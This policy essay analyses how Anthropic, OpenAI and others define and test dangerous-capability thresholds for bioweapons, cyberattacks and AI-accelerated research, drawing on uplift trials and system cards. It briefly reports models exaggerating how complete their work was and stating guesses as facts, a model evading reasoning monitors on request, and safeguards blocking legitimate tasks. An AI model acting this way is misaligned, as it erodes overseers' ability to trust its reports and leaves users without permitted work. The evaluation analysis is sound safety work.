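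The trial shows that a high VCT score is not enough to infer uplift in a laboratory. o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on VCT, yet novices with access to it were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone perform a technique teaches more than reading about it. A VCT score 13 points higher wouldn't necessarily change that.

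Other obstacles could shrink quickly. Newer models may avoid the mistakes that the models in this trial often made on the cloning task. Forty per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Novices may also get better at using models, although those who used them more in this trial were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

The control group's results should stay useful for longer, because they measure a pre-AI baseline for these tasks that doesn't depend on which models exist. But the trial provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and its tasks were separate exercises. So even if a repeat with current models found a large effect, it wouldn't show that a novice could complete a whole project alone.

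### Larger gains on a screen

Models from the same period gave novices much more help with problems they could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

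Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5. The gap between the two measures grows as success becomes more common. In trial B above, success doubles from 40% to 80%, but the odds rise sixfold, from 0.67 to 4. A policy with a cutoff of "three times" should specify whether the cutoff applies to the chance of success or the odds.

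The study also had few participants for its eight sets of problems. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific and programming backgrounds, did the longer computing tasks, typically one each.

On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, a ratio of 5.4. The same fivefold cutoff would therefore flag models of this generation on a written virology test but not in Hong and colleagues' laboratory study. Novices with models also did better than the experts, who scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so part of the novices' lead may reflect extra time.

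The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Uplift could therefore grow without the models improving, as users learn when to trust them. For a task that a model can complete alone, the model's score may be a better guide to future risk than the score of today's users.

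### Novices and experts

Prior knowledge can affect uplift in either direction. Novices have more room to improve, and their low starting point makes large ratios easier to reach. Experts start higher but can ask sharper questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 6% and experts' from 40% to 60%. The novices' rate triples and the experts' rises by half, but the novices gain 4 percentage points and the experts gain 20. Evaluators would therefore focus on novices if the cutoff were a ratio and on experts if it were a percentage-point gain.

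The existing trials don't settle whether novices or trained researchers gain more from AI. Claude Opus 4 produced a ratio of 2.53 in the planning trial and 1.82 in the virology trial with PhD-level experts, but the tasks were different. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices struggle to recognise incorrect answers, which could explain why trained researchers seem to benefit more. In their own trial, they found no sign that prior biology experience changed the models' effect, but nearly all their participants had very little experience.

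A trial should recruit the kind of people named in its threshold. A small gain among experts is weak evidence about novices, and a trial that finds no gain among novices doesn't show that a trained team would gain nothing. Finding suitable participants is hardest for thresholds about state programmes, because a few people with PhDs working for four days on a written protocol are a rough substitute for a funded organisation that can run experiments and learn from its mistakes.

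### When can a trial rule uplift out?

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of whether models help people with harmful tasks. Most found no significant effect, but many were too small for that to be reassuring, and only one had released its data. Few companies have run such trials recently. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in its tally *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

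Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone helps show whether people working with it add anything or merely pass on its answers. They also want researchers to register their plans beforehand through a secure system run by government AI safety institutes, so that sensitive details stay private.

They consider missing a dangerous effect worse than a false alarm, so they advise making a trial large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold rise in the success rate. If 5% of people succeed unaided, a standard calculation suggests that detecting a rise to 25% would take about 75 people per group, which is affordable and close to the size of Hong and colleagues' trial. Detecting a doubling to 10% would take about 715 per group.

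They also recommend equivalence testing when a trial finds no significant effect. Researchers first decide how much uplift would be tolerable, then conclude that the model is below that limit only if the data rule out anything higher. Hong and colleagues' main result would pass with a limit of 2.8 but not 2. A developer that wants to rule out a doubling needs a ratio well below 2. With a ratio of 1.97, like that of Claude Opus 4.5, only an enormous trial could have a margin of error small enough to stay below 2.

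Developers can't run trials this large for every release. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores and reserving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set level. Calibrating these predictions would require trials, and the contrast between VCT scores and laboratory results suggests that written tests would predict practical success poorly. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months. Developers would still have to judge models released between trials on less direct evidence.

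## Where do AI developers draw the line for weapons and cyberattacks?

A trial result has no consequences until a developer compares it with its own thresholds. Some thresholds concern how much a model helps a person of a stated skill level, some whether it can replace a human expert, and some whether it can carry out a dangerous act by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI use all three kinds between them, occasionally combining kinds within one definition.

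| Threshold | Refers to | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Help | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replacement | Stand in for rare specialists in developing new weapons |
| OpenAI High, biology | Help | Meaningfully help novices to create known threats |
| OpenAI Critical, biology | Help or an act | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or produce a threat with no human involved |
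| OpenAI High, cyber | Help or an act | Remove bottlenecks to larger attacks, for example by automating them |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | An act | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them |

OpenAI's two levels also carry different duties. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up routes that have no precedent, and needs safeguards during development too. (OpenAI's 2026 governance framework numbers its tiers instead of naming them, but tiers 2 and 3 match High and Critical.)

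To measure how much a model helps people, evaluators need to compare people who use it with people who don't. To show that it can replace experts, they need to compare it with experts. They need only the model and a target to test whether it can carry out an act such as a cyberattack by itself.

### Help for people with basic training

A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 (chemical and biological) threshold if it gives people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree significant help that lets them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. The weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI's High level for biology covers much the same people, since it defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". But it requires only that they can create a known threat, and it measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. A model that helped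 a student make a known toxin but not spread it could therefore be High for OpenAI without reaching CB-1.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In its September 2025 framework, the biological level also concerns help. A model reaches it if it could help actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Resources are not the same as skill, so evaluators would still have to decide whether to recruit, for example, a rich group with no scientists or a biologist with no money for a trial.

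Anthropic's latest CB-1 decision was about a model it released in September 2026 in two versions: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. In the summary of the system card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed discussion it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. It had already treated weaker models as CB-1 out of caution, so it did the same with this one.

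Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test for CB-1 and set a mark for each one beyond which it considers a result notable.

| Test | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that passes screening | All five criteria for all 10 pathogens | All five for 1 of 10 |

The long virology tasks have a fixed pass mark, the Virology Capabilities Test has an expert baseline, and the screening test comes close to measuring whether a model can carry out a particular act. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert baseline, but it only just passed the fixed mark on one of the long tasks and fell far short on the screening test. Anthropic plans to drop the screening test because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work biologically.

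None of these tests includes a novice, so none directly measures the help that CB-1 covers. Anthropic concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold. That uncertainty doesn't change its safeguards, which include real-time filters, access controls and protection against theft. Anthropic says that once such protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is sensible for one company, but it leaves outsiders with little idea of how much help its models now give or how fast that help is growing.

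### From helping experts to replacing them

CB-2 covers novel weapons, and until May 2026 it too referred to help. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, describes the earlier version in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 26 May, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. The model would have to enable a well-resourced team to do all the work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

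Anthropic adds detail in footnotes to the Claude Opus 4.8 system card. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. The "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds. "Otherwise" means in a world with only the AI models of 2023, so the baseline is fixed. The weapons covered could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.

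The new wording changes which evidence counts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team of recent PhDs has a 2% chance of developing such a weapon alone, a 6% chance with a model, and a 30% chance with a world-leading specialist. The model triples the team's chance, which sounds like significant help, but it is a poor substitute for the specialist, who multiplies the chance by 15. If the specialist could raise the team's chance only to 6%, the same model would be a complete substitute.

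Trials of how much a model improves experts' work were direct evidence about the threshold before May, but now they are only indirect evidence. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, PhD-level participants scored 1.97 times as high with the model as without it. None of them was a world-leading specialist, so the result can't show how close the model came to replacing one.

Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, and believes that its past arguments for why models hadn't crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. That may be true, but "clarification" understates the change, because a model could cross the old threshold by making expert teams much faster and still not cross the new one. Anthropic says it is uncertain how far Opus 4.8 could accelerate weapons development by people who already have the expertise. That uncertainty would have been a reason to hesitate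 under the old wording, but it matters much less under the new one. Anthropic did publicly log the change as a revision and publish a marked-up copy of the policy.

OpenAI's Critical level for biology still depends partly on how much a model helps a person. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or by completing the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. A model could meet the first condition by giving an expert one missing piece, even if it were far from able to replace the expert. The two companies could therefore test the same model for the same danger, agree on every result, and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

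A replacement threshold is also hard to test because its human baseline must come from world-leading specialists, the smallest comparison group. If the relevant fields have 300 such specialists, a baseline of 15 would require recruiting 5% of them, and many would have good reasons to decline a study that involves planning a weapon for several days.

### Why Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2

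Anthropic relied mainly on experts who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rated its help on a fixed scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Higher scores compare its help to that of human specialists. A 1 corresponds to a specialist with one or two years' experience, and a 3 to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A 4 means rare insights "comparable to world-leading expert", which is the level that CB-2 describes.

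Nobody has given any Claude model a 4. The biology experts' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. The three chemistry ratings span most of the scale, so they may depend as much on the rater, or on how the rater used the model, as on the model itself.

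A planning exercise gave stronger support to the idea that a model can replace specialist knowledge. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with somebody skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

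Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist knowledge. That is close to what CB-2 describes, at least for planning. But every team used the model, so generalists and specialists might have scored alike without it. The sample was also too small to show whether specialists had an advantage. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten, so even that result would have been weak evidence. Finally, the specialists had relevant training but were not necessarily among the few hundred best in the world.

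Mythos 5.1 did better still on a narrow technical task. It had to use a set of measurements to work out how RNA sequences affect an unknown property, then design new sequences that would score highly. Fifty-seven people recruited from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology had done the same task in at most two to three hours. Anthropic set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of these people's scores and the best individual score. The model passed the lower threshold on both prediction and design, and its prediction score exceeded the 90th percentile. One of its eight attempts beat the best person at prediction, but the higher threshold required its average score to do so. Anthropic concludes that the model matches top performers in this labour market on such tasks, and regards this as a necessary but insufficient sign that it can design new biological sequences.

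Anthropic decided against applying CB-2 to the model because of weaknesses the experts noticed. The model rarely had original ideas and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It built on weak questions instead of challenging them, and reassured users about real obstacles until they objected. It occasionally misreported the findings of published studies, and its experimental plans could ignore limits on space or staff. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes. This is a serious flaw in a substitute for expertise, because a team without that expertise wouldn't notice the mistakes.

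A group of Anthropic science fellows, who followed similar instructions to the experts, had the same difficulty. The model contributed much to their designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had needed their own knowledge to ask the model useful questions.

The decision seems reasonable, since CB-2 requires replacing a specialist across a whole project and Mythos 5.1 has matched good specialists only on parts of one. However, it rests on judgments about originality and strategy, for which Anthropic has no numerical threshold, and Anthropic holds its conclusion with "some uncertainty". Most of the experts used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, whose weaknesses in these areas may have been more pronounced than the final model's. Anthropic also warns that even experienced researchers struggle to get the most out of a model.

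Partly for these reasons, Anthropic restricted access to some research biology capabilities in Mythos 5.1, as it had with the previous Mythos model, even though it judged that neither model had reached the CB-2 threshold.

Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8, a weaker model from May 2026, much more simply, without expert sessions or uplift trials. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had fallen short of CB-2, and Opus 4.8 was less capable overall, so Anthropic inferred that it fell short too. This approach saves a lot of work, but it depends on the earlier decision being right and on the weaker model being weaker in every way that matters. Opus 4.8 predicted the properties of the full set of RNA sequences slightly better than Mythos Preview (0.786 against 0.768), though it was worse at designing them.

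### Critical cyber capability: an act with no human baseline

OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks combines the help a model gives people with the actions it takes itself. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes a model that gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets".

The Critical level is defined only by what a model can do. A model reaches it if it can find flaws that defenders don't yet know about in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and, without help, turn them into working attacks of every severity, known as zero-day exploits. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

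An evaluator can test this without knowing how well people do. If a model breaks into a hardened system unaided, the result is the same however long the best human hackers would have taken. The evaluator also doesn't need to know how much the model would help a novice, because no novice needs to take part.

The definition still depends on what people have done. A system counts as hardened largely because skilled attackers have tried to break into it and mostly failed, and a strategy is new if nobody has used it before. If attackers became much better, defenders would harden their systems further, and the same definition would describe a more difficult attack. A policy could avoid this by naming particular systems as they stood on a given date, but it would soon become a poor guide to danger.

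Thresholds based on acts are more practical in cybersecurity than in biology. A developer can let a model attack a browser on an isolated computer, then report any flaw it finds and help fix it, but can't let a model create a new pathogen as a test. Developers therefore have to infer biological ability from partial tasks and from how much the model helps people, which is probably why most biological thresholds refer to people.

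### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level less than four weeks after it suspected so. On 7 August, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities. It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

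Before it was sure that Astra met the threshold, OpenAI tightened its security controls, began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet the new requirements. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. This fits OpenAI's governance framework, in which the company says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. By 18 August it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

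On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. That score alone is weak evidence for the Critical level, which requires finding unknown flaws, and OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

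The most direct evidence came from expert-led sessions in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into working attacks on each. OpenAI compares Astra's results with its previous model's but gives no human scores.

OpenAI doesn't specify which of the two conditions Astra met, but the evidence it describes mostly concerns finding and exploiting flaws. A sceptic could question whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems, or how much the experts' guidance contributed. But a flaw in a widely used browser exposes a great many computers, and when the danger is this large, it makes sense to resolve doubts in favour of stronger safeguards. Even with an act-based threshold, OpenAI had to judge whether Astra's successes were enough to meet it, though it didn't have to judge how Astra compared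 with people.

This decision ended in a clear "yes", while Anthropic still can't say with full confidence whether its models have crossed CB-1, because the ability to find flaws is easier to demonstrate than uplift. If a model finds flaws, that is strong evidence that it has the ability, although a failure to find them never rules it out. No single success proves uplift, because a novice who succeeds with a model might have succeeded without it.

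OpenAI released Astra on 3 September even though the model had reached the Critical level. That level requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI judged that it had them. It initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters are meant to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

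Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade such monitors when testers instruct it to.

In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports cyber results separately from its decisions under the Responsible Scaling Policy, mostly as comparisons with earlier Claude models. These comparisons show that Mythos 5.1 is the strongest cyber model Anthropic has released, but they don't measure it against a human baseline or an absolute scale.

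### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has models attack a simulated company network and records how far they get through the 32 steps required. It also estimates how long a human expert would need for the same attack, which adds a human baseline to the test.

The step count doesn't depend on that estimate. Suppose the estimate is 20 hours, and evaluators later find a specialist who can finish in 10. A policy that required action once a model could do "20 hours of expert work" would no longer apply to a model that completed the exercise, but one that required action once a model completed all 32 steps still would. The human time is still useful for judging what the result means. If an attack takes an expert 20 minutes, its difficulty was never much of a barrier to criminals, but it may have been if the attack takes several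 days.

Step counts are hard to interpret because the steps may differ in difficulty and importance. A model that completes 16 of 32 steps hasn't done half the damage of a successful attack, and may have done none if the attacker's goal was at the end. Completing the whole exercise is therefore a more natural threshold than completing some number of steps. Even that wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, because a simulated network is not a hardened real-world system.

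### "Significant" and "meaningful"

Most of these thresholds don't specify a number. Anthropic's CB-1 requires that a model "significantly help" people, and OpenAI's High level for biology requires "meaningful" assistance. In the laboratory trial of novices, the best estimate was that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Even if that estimate were exact, one reader could call that increase meaningful and another could call it negligible without either misreading the policy.

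*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment of twelve companies by the research organisation SaferAI, makes a similar criticism of words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Stelling, Murray and their co-authors scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so part of each company's shortfall comes from not adopting practices its competitors already use.

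The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and scoring involves judgment. But outsiders can check written commitments, and under California's Senate Bill 53, a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework. If a company's policy set the limit at making novices three times as likely to succeed, a regulator could establish whether the company had ignored a trial that reached that limit. This would be much harder to establish if the policy referred only to "meaningful" assistance.

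Developers have reasons for keeping some discretion. OpenAI treats test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, and points out that its automated tests measure only proxies for danger. It therefore makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and also considers how sound each test was. A strict numerical rule could force a company to act on a faulty test, or allow it to do nothing when experts were alarmed but the score was just below the threshold.

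Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility after it failed to meet two of its own numerical commitments. Its first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to ensure that tests would give warning before a larger model became dangerous. A year later Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one area to establish this margin, and that it couldn't predict such margins with confidence using its current methods. It had also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline to allow better testing, and it then extended the interval to six months. Stelling and her co-authors accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but object that it prevents outsiders from judging a company's plans before the danger arrives.

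These are good reasons to be flexible about evidence, but weaker reasons to leave the threshold itself vague. A company could define significant help as doubling a novice's chance of success, and still use its judgment about whether the evidence showed a doubling. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold of this kind, which set a critical capability level for cyberattacks at cutting the cost or resources of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The September version replaced the number with a requirement that the help be enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, which is closer to what matters but harder for anyone else to check.

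For replacement thresholds, a company could at least say beforehand what would change its mind. Anthropic already has a rating scale whose top level matches CB-2. It could announce how many independent experts would have to give a model that rating, and for which parts of a project, while keeping its discretion over everything else. Readers of the next system card would then know what to look for.

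## When does AI count as replacing or speeding up AI researchers?

AI developers can compare their models with their own expert researchers every working day. Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for AI research because models that help build better models could create new dangers faster than people can find and control them. Some of these thresholds are met when a model can substitute for people, as with Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for weapons, and others are met when AI progress reaches a certain speed.

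| Threshold | Refers to | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A job | Fully automate entry-level AI research |
| Anthropic, 2026, first condition | A job | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |
| Anthropic, 2026, second condition | A rate | Double the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI High | Help | Match the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer |
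| OpenAI Critical, first condition | A job | Act as a superhuman research scientist |
| OpenAI Critical, second condition | A rate | Produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

### Asking the staff

Anthropic introduced the entry-level threshold in March 2025, when it split its AI research threshold into two levels. If a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. The higher level was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", roughly the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it.

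Automated research tasks soon became a poor way to judge whether a model had reached this threshold. Models beat the best human scores on many of them but still didn't seem able to do a junior researcher's whole job. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic therefore relied on a survey of its staff. It would conclude that the model was below the threshold if a majority thought the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and a majority thought using it made them less than three times as productive.

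A majority rule leaves out the evidence in a dissenting minority's answers. Suppose 16 people are asked whether a model could do the job, and four say yes. Under the rule, that result is enough to conclude that the model has not reached the threshold. But if each person has a 40% chance of answering yes when the model can do the job, and a 5% chance when it can't, four yeses are about 16 times as likely if it can. This would raise an initial estimate of 10% that the model can do the job to about 65%.

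Lowering the cutoff wouldn't be enough to fix the survey. If enthusiastic staff had a 20% chance of answering yes about a model that couldn't do the job, the same four answers would lower the 10% suspicion that the model can do it to about 5%. Nobody knows these rates, because checking them would require a model that everyone agrees can replace a junior researcher, and there hasn't been one. Anthropic could at least survey only people who had used the model for a week or two, and publish the exact questions.

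In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and was becoming more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible precaution because it meant less depended on the survey.

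### From a job to a rate of progress

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), explaining that capability levels fixed in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The new policy described the AI research threshold as the point at which AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

This wording did not specify what had to double. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

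According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model also crosses the new threshold if it can substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. This is far more demanding than the old entry-level threshold, which a model would have crossed if it could do every junior researcher's job but no senior researcher's. Such a model would now cross the threshold only if it doubled the pace of progress.

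A threshold based on the rate of progress, unlike one based on a job description, doesn't require evaluators to decide how good a typical junior researcher is. It also measures the danger more directly, because the danger is that people will have too little time to prepare for the next model. But evaluators then need a measure of progress on which "twice as fast" has a definite meaning, and a way to tell how much of any acceleration is due to AI.

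### Why productivity can double when progress doesn't

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 writing code and 50 waiting for experiments to run on limited computing power. If a model doubles their coding speed, the coding takes 25 days and the project takes 75, so progress is 1.33 times as fast.

| Coding speed | Length of project | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
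| 1× | 100 days | 1× |
| 2× | 75 days | 1.33× |
| 4× | 62.5 days | 1.6× |
| 10× | 55 days | 1.82× |
| Instant | 50 days | 2× |

In this example, faster coding alone doubles the speed of progress only if coding takes no time at all. The limit depends on how much of the work has to wait for computing power. If experiments took up 20 of the 100 days instead of 50, instant coding would make progress five times as fast. A model could also save computing power by helping researchers choose better experiments. If it doubled coding speed and halved the number of experiments needed, the project would take 50 days, again doubling the speed of progress.

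Five days after the clarification, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff had estimated how much more productive the model made them than working without AI, and the geometric mean of their estimates was around fourfold. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than twofold. The survey would have suggested that Mythos Preview was well past the threshold on the productivity reading, but the model was below it on the capabilities reading.

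Anthropic describes the clarification as minor, and it is a sensible reading because the danger comes from how fast capabilities grow. But the clarification chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to cross, and the difference between the two readings was large enough to change the result in a real case. The fourfold figure may be too high, as METR suspects, but even half of it would have meant a doubling of productivity.

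Progress can also fail to double because research is getting harder. Suppose that without AI, progress would now run at 60% of its 2018–2024 rate. A model that made it two-thirds faster would only restore the old rate, and reaching the threshold would require making it 3.3 times as fast. This may be part of what is happening, since Anthropic believes that its own use of AI has been a key factor in "maintaining the current rate of progress". The comparison with 2018–2024 therefore measures how fast capabilities are improving, but could hide how much the company already depends on AI to keep up that pace.

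### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers, relative to what they could do in 2024, as much as giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. The 2024 baseline is fixed, but the help is measured against that of a human assistant. OpenAI would struggle to test this because it would have to know how much more its researchers would achieve if each of them had such an assistant.

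The High level could also be much easier to reach than Anthropic's doubling. In the example above, suppose a human assistant would double each researcher's coding speed. A model that did the same would reach High, but progress would be only 1.33 times as fast. A shortage of computing power limits what the human assistant and the model can add equally, so it doesn't make High harder to reach.

The forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also considers the High level fairly low, and argues that models below it are not frightening in this respect. Reaching High triggers only security controls, and its author would prefer that it also triggered safeguards against misaligned models inside the company. That seems right, since a model would speed up AI research mainly inside the company.

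At the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach this level in two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second, the lagging indicator, is a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), with that speed sustained for several months.

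A company whose progress had tripled because of AI would therefore have crossed Anthropic's twofold threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one. The baselines also differ, since Anthropic uses the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024 and OpenAI uses the rate in 2024. If progress in 2024 was already 1.5 times as fast as the 2018–2024 average, OpenAI's threshold would be 7.5 times that average, compared with two times for Anthropic's.

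The lagging indicator could come too late to be useful. At five times the 2024 speed, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of 2024 progress during three months of confirmation, before it had to halt. The leading indicator is meant to warn earlier, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that OpenAI hasn't defined it. Models are already superhuman at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI would need to specify what else a "superhuman research-scientist" must do.

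The post also criticizes the lack of external evaluators for self-improvement, the only tracked category without them in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, whereas SecureBio and government institutes helped test the model's biological or cyber capabilities. It proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI wrote in a blog post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, that "fully autonomous" self-improvement "is not happening today". That is relevant to the leading indicator, but it doesn't rule out the lagging one, because progress could in principle become five times as fast while people were still directing the research. (The rewrite of the framework that Constantin reported may change these definitions.)

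### The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had met neither of its conditions. To judge whether the model could replace researchers, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience using it before release. Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored important instructions. It sometimes kept repeating actions that weren't working, or destroyed its own work. Anthropic considers these weaknesses milder than those of some earlier models, but it gives no specific examples, so outsiders can't judge how serious they are.

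Anthropic also has a test, CoBench, that uses real problems its engineers have solved. The model receives the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood at some past date, and has to find the cause of a problem. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model capable of replacing its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5 and somewhat higher than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic considers this result further evidence that Mythos 5.1 can't replace its research staff.

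If Anthropic has placed the 85% mark correctly, a score below it helps rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. A higher score doesn't show that the model has crossed it, because finding the cause of a fault is only part of a researcher's job. The mark is also Anthropic's estimate of what a substitute would score, and the system card includes no score for engineers on the same problems under the same conditions.

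Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to judge whether progress has accelerated. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, against 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5. All three scores are above the trend from before Mythos Preview, but Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress then continued at the old rate.

The index is too imprecise to detect a recent doubling in the pace of progress. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, nearly 11 points. Anthropic's models have gained roughly 14 points a year since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic fixed at 130 for June 2024. If that pace had doubled four months before Mythos 5.1, the model would have scored about five points above the trend, less than half the width of its interval. Comparisons between models that took the same tests are probably more precise, but a short acceleration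 would still be easy to miss.

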